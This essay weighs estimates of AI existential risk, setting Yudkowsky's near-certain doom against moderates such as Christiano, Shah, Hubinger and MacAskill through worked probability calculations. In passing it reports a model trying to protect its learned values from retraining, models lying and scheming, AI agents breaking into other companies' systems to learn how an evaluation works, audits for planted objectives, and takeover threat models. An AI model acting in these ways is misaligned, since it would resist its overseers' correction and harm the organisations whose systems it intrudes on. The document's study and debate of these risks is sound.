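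On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January. He argued that six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

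Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. But the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the filing for its November IPO. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the critic accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records could confirm the dates.

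Even if the delay is genuine, the extra care may not be enough. Amodei writes that people can make the risks of AI very small with the right choices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. They could agree on every fact about the delay and still disagree about whether the extra care is enough, because they differ on how hard alignment is.

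### What is missing for the researchers

Nearly all of these records are about companies. They bear on point 42, which is about organisations and their plans, and on whether executives listen to warnings. They provide little evidence about point 38's claim that researchers choose soft problems and cannot recognise real progress. The index does count the safety research that companies publish, but companies could publish many papers even if everything Yudkowsky says about the field were true.

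The dismissals even fit badly with point 38. Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on monitoring what models write while they reason, and Korbak kept pressing an unwelcome concern about it inside a company that could fire him. Whatever the truth about their dismissal, this doesn't look like the behaviour of people who only want to publish an easy success.

Records about the research itself would look more like the audit in which four teams searched for a planted objective. Researchers could repeat that test on each new generation of models, with organisers who know the objective and publish how often the auditors miss it. If auditors missed it more often as models improved, pessimists could cite a trend in numbers that moderates could check.

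## How much the field's behaviour can raise the odds of doom

If auditors started to miss more planted goals with each generation of models, and researchers turned out to be choosing easy problems, as Yudkowsky says they are, moderates would have to accept this as bad news. They could still reject near-certain doom, because the harm a weak field does depends on how hard alignment is.

### A calculation with made-up numbers

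Suppose a moderate thinks there is a 40 percent chance that alignment is hard. If it is easy, she thinks doom is 5 percent likely however the field behaves. If it is hard, she thinks doom is 70 percent likely with a competent field and 98 percent likely with an incompetent one. These figures are only illustrative.

| | Chance of doom with a competent field | Chance of doom with an incompetent field |
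|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy (60% likely) | 5% | 5% |
| Alignment is hard (40% likely) | 70% | 98% |
| Overall | 31% | 42% |

The bottom row averages the two rows above it, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. With an incompetent field, for example, the risk is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 98, or about 42 percent. If she starts with even odds on whether the field is competent, she puts the risk at about 37 percent, so learning that it is incompetent raises her estimate by between five and six points.

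That is a lot when the outcome is everyone's death. But nothing she could learn about researchers would raise her estimate much further. Even if an incompetent field made doom certain whenever alignment was hard, her estimate would rise only to 43 percent, because she still thinks alignment is probably easy. Christiano makes the same point without numbers in disagreement 21 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He researches cases where almost everything works against us, but he thinks "you can get a lot of survival probability from easier worlds".

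To reach 95 percent with an incompetent field, she would have to be about 97 percent sure that alignment is hard. That confidence has to come from arguments about alignment itself, not from facts about researchers' careers. *IABIED Book Review*, a January 2026 assessment of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also treats the difficulty of alignment as the central point of dispute. The reviewer was at first puzzled that the two could be so sure about something so uncertain, but then compared their position to a lottery, where you have no idea which number will win but can be very confident that it won't be yours. If only a tiny share of possible goals are compatible with human survival, and developers have little control over which goals an AI gets, it will almost certainly get goals that are incompatible with it.

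This is the right kind of argument, since it would hold even if every safety researcher were brilliant and selfless. The reviewer supports the part about poor aim with an experiment from 2022. Researchers trained an AI to reach a coin in a game, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked it up. So training can produce a goal that nobody intended. But moderates object to the lottery comparison because a lottery draw is random and training isn't. In disagreement 18, Christiano suggests animal breeding as a better analogy. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour, though breeding might stop working far beyond that range.

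The calculation favours moderates in one respect, since it assumes that the field's behaviour makes no difference if alignment is easy. Christiano himself says that people may well fail at an easy problem. If an incompetent field would fail at it 30 percent of the time, the overall risk is 57 percent instead of 42. But for the risk to reach 95 percent this way, the field would have to fail at the easy problem 93 percent of the time.

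Alignment may also have more than two possible levels of difficulty. Chris Olah has suggested spreading one's probability over a range of levels and treating each new safety technique as covering a bit more of that range. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that alignment is easy, a 40 percent chance that it is middling and a 30 percent chance that it is so hard that doom is 98 percent likely whatever the field does. If a competent field would fail at a middling problem 20 percent of the time and an incompetent one 80 percent of the time, the overall risk is 39 percent with the competent field and 63 percent with the incompetent one. The field's behaviour then makes a large difference to the estimate, most of all for people who think the problem is middling, and hardly any for someone who is sure it is at the hardest level.

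In 2023 Christiano roughly estimated a 15 percent chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, rising to about 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent it. If people continued to make no effort indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80 to 90 percent likely, though he doubted that such a scenario was fully coherent. The person he was talking to put the risk at 95 percent or more if governments and companies failed to act effectively. Christiano said he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and thought it might be reasonable for someone confident that it was real and hard to fix to double his estimates.

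So a moderate can think that the field's conduct matters enormously. But no effort at all is much worse than what Yudkowsky describes in point 38, a field of people who try and mostly make no progress.

### Failure as evidence of difficulty

The pessimists' best answer is that the field's record is also evidence of how hard the problem is. Yudkowsky has worked on alignment for more than twenty years, others have joined him, and nobody has solved it. We would expect this if alignment were very hard.

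Suppose such a lack of progress is three times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. The moderate's odds that it is hard then rise from 2 to 3 up to 2 to 1, which takes her probability from 40 to 67 percent. If she also thinks the field is incompetent, her estimate of the overall risk rises to about 67 percent. Learning about incompetence alone raised it by only five or six points. She is still well short of near-certainty, since she would need a likelihood ratio of about 45, rather than 3, to become 97 percent sure that alignment is hard.

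Even a likelihood ratio of 3 requires a strong assumption about the people who tried to solve alignment. If alignment is hard, their failure so far was close to certain. For failure to be only a third as likely if alignment is easy, they must have had about a two in three chance of making clear progress in that case.

Christiano disputes this assumption in disagreement 11. He thinks Yudkowsky's confidence comes largely from his own experience of working on alignment, whereas society as a whole has spent very little effort on it. He adds that MIRI would probably be unable to make significant progress on most problems that established research fields routinely solve. His example is corrigibility, an AI's acceptance of correction from its developers. MIRI looked for a "coherent formula for corrigibility" and didn't find one, which Christiano says is not much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.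 If a group would fail at nine out of ten solvable problems, its failure at this one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, which raises the moderate's probability that alignment is hard from 40 to 43 percent.

The same disagreement came up in 2025, after an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind gave a talk about AI risk at his old college. He said he felt there was at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, but he didn't think it was a hard computer science problem to get an AI to prioritise the goals its makers intended. A reader of the published talk was shocked that he could dismiss a problem MIRI had worked on for two decades without solving. The researcher answered that MIRI had failed partly because it was philosophically confused and had made incorrect assumptions about the problem.

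If he is right, MIRI's failure shows that its approach didn't work, but not whether others will. But he gave no details, and people who have moved on from a research programme often think its founders were confused. Another reader argued that present methods still can't instil the intended goals accurately enough to hold once an AI can get around human control, or keep working when the AI is doing things very unlike anything in its training. That argument is about the methods themselves, so it doesn't depend on who was confused.

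At least one AI forecast has already failed because it judged a problem by progress with a single approach. The economist Robin Hanson once extrapolated from the progress of researchers building elegant probabilistic models and concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* says he was probably right about how long that research would have taken, but neural networks bypassed it. The writer thinks the work that Yudkowsky and Soares consider so hard is similar in character to that research. The comparison is suggestive, but companies could tell that neural networks worked because their products got better. An approach that bypassed MIRI's difficulties would be harder to recognise because, as Yudkowsky argues, some failures stay hidden until an AI is powerful.

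Disagreement 11 also dates from June 2022, and the field has since gained many more people and much more money. As the number of capable people trying different approaches grows, failure becomes harder to explain by lack of effort or by one group's assumptions. Five more years of well-funded failure would therefore justify raising the odds of doom by a larger factor than MIRI's whole history does.

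Yudkowsky's low opinion of the field weakens his argument here. If a class never opened the textbook, its failing an exam is weak evidence that the exam was hard. Similarly, if researchers avoid the lethal problems and can't recognise progress on them, as he says in point 38, we would expect them to fail whether those problems are hard or easy. Their failure is good evidence of difficulty only if they were capable people who seriously tried. In that case, the moderate should use the figures for a competent field, and her overall risk is about 48 percent rather than 67.

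Yudkowsky can avoid this problem by saying that MIRI made the serious attempt and almost everyone else is incompetent. That position is consistent and close to what he says. But then most of his evidence from failure comes from one small institute, and Christiano considers that evidence weak.

### Counting difficulty twice

A pessimist who combines these arguments can easily count the same fact twice. In point 23 of the List, for instance, MIRI's failure over corrigibility is already one of the reasons for thinking that alignment is hard. Suppose a reader gives that failure a likelihood ratio of 3 and goes from 40 to 67 percent. If the reader then reads in Section C that the field has made no progress and multiplies the odds by 3 again, the result is 86 percent, although Section C may only describe the same failure again.

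Four independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise the reader's probability of doom from 40 percent to 98 percent. But four failed attempts by the same few people, all using the same assumptions, provide little more evidence than one.

The argument from surviving worlds has this problem too. Yudkowsky expects those worlds to have had a plan for decades because he thinks alignment is so hard. Someone who agrees that it is that hard has already factored in most of the effect of a late start, so they shouldn't raise their estimate of doom much further when they learn there was no early plan.

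Moderates can make the same mistake in reverse. Well-behaved chatbots might suggest that alignment is easy or that the people who trained them are good at it. Someone who takes them as full evidence of both counts the same evidence twice.

### What the moderates believe

The moderates' estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods and outcomes. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, including takeovers by AIs that other AIs had built. In the same set of figures, he gave a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, through a takeover or otherwise. He asked readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures".

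His September 2026 estimates, 4 percent over one year and 15 percent over three, are for loss of control alone. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he writes that AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that in the six months after that, algorithms might improve more than they have in the almost ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In lectures that November, he predicted much faster gains in AI capabilities in 2027 and 2028, according to 80,000 Hours. He has become more worried mainly because of what he expects AI systems to do, and how soon.

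Rohin Shah is one of the more optimistic safety researchers. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a 2019 discussion, reports that he was about 90 percent confident that AI would be safe by default. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded on 4 December 2025, he still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He said that the many arguments that it could happen justify a lot of work on preventing it, but that none is strong enough to make him expect it.

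Shah has several reasons, which he calls "disjunctive" in the 80,000 Hours transcript, meaning that any one of them might be enough. He would expect a model to learn to grab short-term reward rather than pursue ambitious plans over years, because developers were training models on tasks lasting a week at most. He had also looked into cases of models lying and scheming, and thought that most didn't resemble a competent AI with an ambitious goal of its own. In one well-known Anthropic experiment, a model tried to protect its learned values from being changed, and Shah thinks this is arguably what its developers had trained it to do. He expects to see most problems coming, because researchers can already practise on weaker versions of them.

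The first of these reasons may stop applying, since developers keep giving models longer tasks. Shah also spoke before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. An AI that does this to find out how an evaluation works still has a fairly short-term goal, but pursues it much more competently than the models in the cases he had studied.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is more worried than Shah. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger replied, agreeing with Coxon that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at above 10 percent within the next decade, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He thought the risk from present models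 was low, but he worried that AI might improve itself into superintelligence, and he said this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

Hubinger, whose job is to help produce a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, also said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have one, and was not clearly on track to. This is most of what Yudkowsky says in point 42. "Above 10 percent" sets no upper limit, so Hubinger's private figure may be much higher. But he evidently doesn't think the lack of a plan is enough to show that doom will happen.

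Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the harm a misaligned AI could do. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, his September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he gives no percentage for the odds of doom. He is quite sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he expects the world to be very different by the time superintelligence is built. He thinks it will probably have had quite powerful AI for a while, and that researchers will be much more used to seeing AIs do harmful things that nobody intended. He thinks this gives people many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that the book almost ignores these opportunities.

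A reader of the review put the opposing case well. The reader had read or skimmed nearly every AI safety paper of 2024 and thought the field had no principled understanding of anything. In the reader's view, Shlegeris was hoping that AI assistance would take people from alchemy to landing on the moon at the first attempt in about three years. The reader considered that only "moderately crazy", but thought anyone hearing the plan for the first time should be very worried. This argument uses the field's condition fairly, as evidence about whether people will be ready in time, though it doesn't show that AI assistance will fail.

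The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, gave the lowest figures of the group in 2025. He called the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, gave 1 to 40 percent as an example of that view, and put his own estimate at 1 to 10 percent. He expects people to use each generation of AI to help align the next. His best guess was that once AI had automated AI research, one year would bring three to five years of progress at the current rate. That would be very fast but might leave time to react. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance to a much larger speed-up.

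Shlegeris, who knows MacAskill's views, explained that MacAskill is more hopeful about what will happen if AI companies aren't thoughtful and competent, and isn't counting on them to be. In terms of the first calculation, MacAskill thinks there is a good chance that alignment is in the top row of the table.

Clara Collier's main disagreement with the book is about its certainty. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares promised to show that present techniques will necessarily fail, but explain only why they might. In her exchange with Max Harms, she wrote that she would agree with a weaker claim, that there is an "Unacceptably High Chance" of everyone dying. She claims only that gradual progress might save us. She also doubts that an AI could take over the world just by being clever enough. The biologists she consulted were very sceptical that it could design the necessary organisms without many slow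 laboratory experiments.

### When a smaller risk is enough

If Collier already finds the chance of catastrophe unacceptable, her disagreement with the pessimists may seem to matter little in practice. Rob Bensinger made a similar argument in September 2025, in reply to MacAskill's short review of the book. He listed several assumptions he thought MacAskill was relying on, including that alignment is fairly easy, that researchers will have enough time and that even the least careful companies will act responsibly. He thought it hard to be more than 90 percent confident that all of them hold, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. He wrote that you would stop your family from boarding a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

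Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly compares a 10 percent estimate of AI doom to Boeing's head of safety announcing that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Researchers may use the number as shorthand for being very unsure about a new technology, but other people hear it as that kind of warning. A 10 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, and no regulator would approve a drug or a reactor with that level of risk.

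MacAskill replied that Bensinger had misread him on several points. He called the present situation crazy and said the ability to slow AI development in future would be extremely valuable. But he pointed out that the book isn't arguing for a 10 percent chance of ruin, and that he hadn't argued against that. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all the work people might do, with AI's help and perhaps with extra time, would not be enough. A reader asked in return why we should be so confident that it would be.

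To show that companies shouldn't go ahead as they are, Bensinger needs to show only that nobody can be confident present methods will work. Yudkowsky and Soares have to show something much stronger, that we can be confident these methods will fail. The moderates' figures are enough for Bensinger's purpose, and evidence that the field is weak may be too, but it doesn't follow that the case for near-certain doom is any stronger.

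We also can't work out what to do instead from a 10 percent risk alone. In one version of Bensinger's plane example, the plane is the only flight out of a war zone, so the passengers may have to board, though they should look desperately for something better. Shlegeris thinks the world should demand that AI developers keep the probability of extinction extremely low, and that it is making a huge error by not being far more cautious. Yet he prefers a series of smaller measures to the book's proposal for strict international limits on AI chips. Shah said in 2023 that he would generally favour slowing AI down if the whole world did it. MacAskill has gone back and forth, and in 2025 he leaned towards thinking that slightly faster progress now would be mildly good, because society would recognise the danger sooner and the most dangerous period might be more gradual.

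The size of the risk matters when people choose between these measures. A moderate who thinks a set of modest safeguards would cut the risk from 40 percent to 30 has good reason to work on them, and may worry that a campaign for a global ban will distract from them. Someone who thinks the same safeguards would cut the risk from 99 percent to 98 will see the ban as the only thing worth much effort. One of MacAskill's readers complained that his "easier wins" weren't wins at all, because they were unlikely to get the risk below even 50 percent.

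Overstating the danger can also put people off. MacAskill described a conversation with someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety. This person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that a stupid idea and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big part of the reason. This is only one conversation, and other donors may have given money because Yudkowsky alarmed them.

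Bensinger later said that he had probably misunderstood MacAskill. He added that MIRI cares far more about whether people see the companies as reckless and want governments to step in than about whether they put the risk at 20 to 50 percent or much higher. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims matter most for deciding what to do. But he said it was reasonable for reviewers to respond to the stronger claim, because Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build their book around it.
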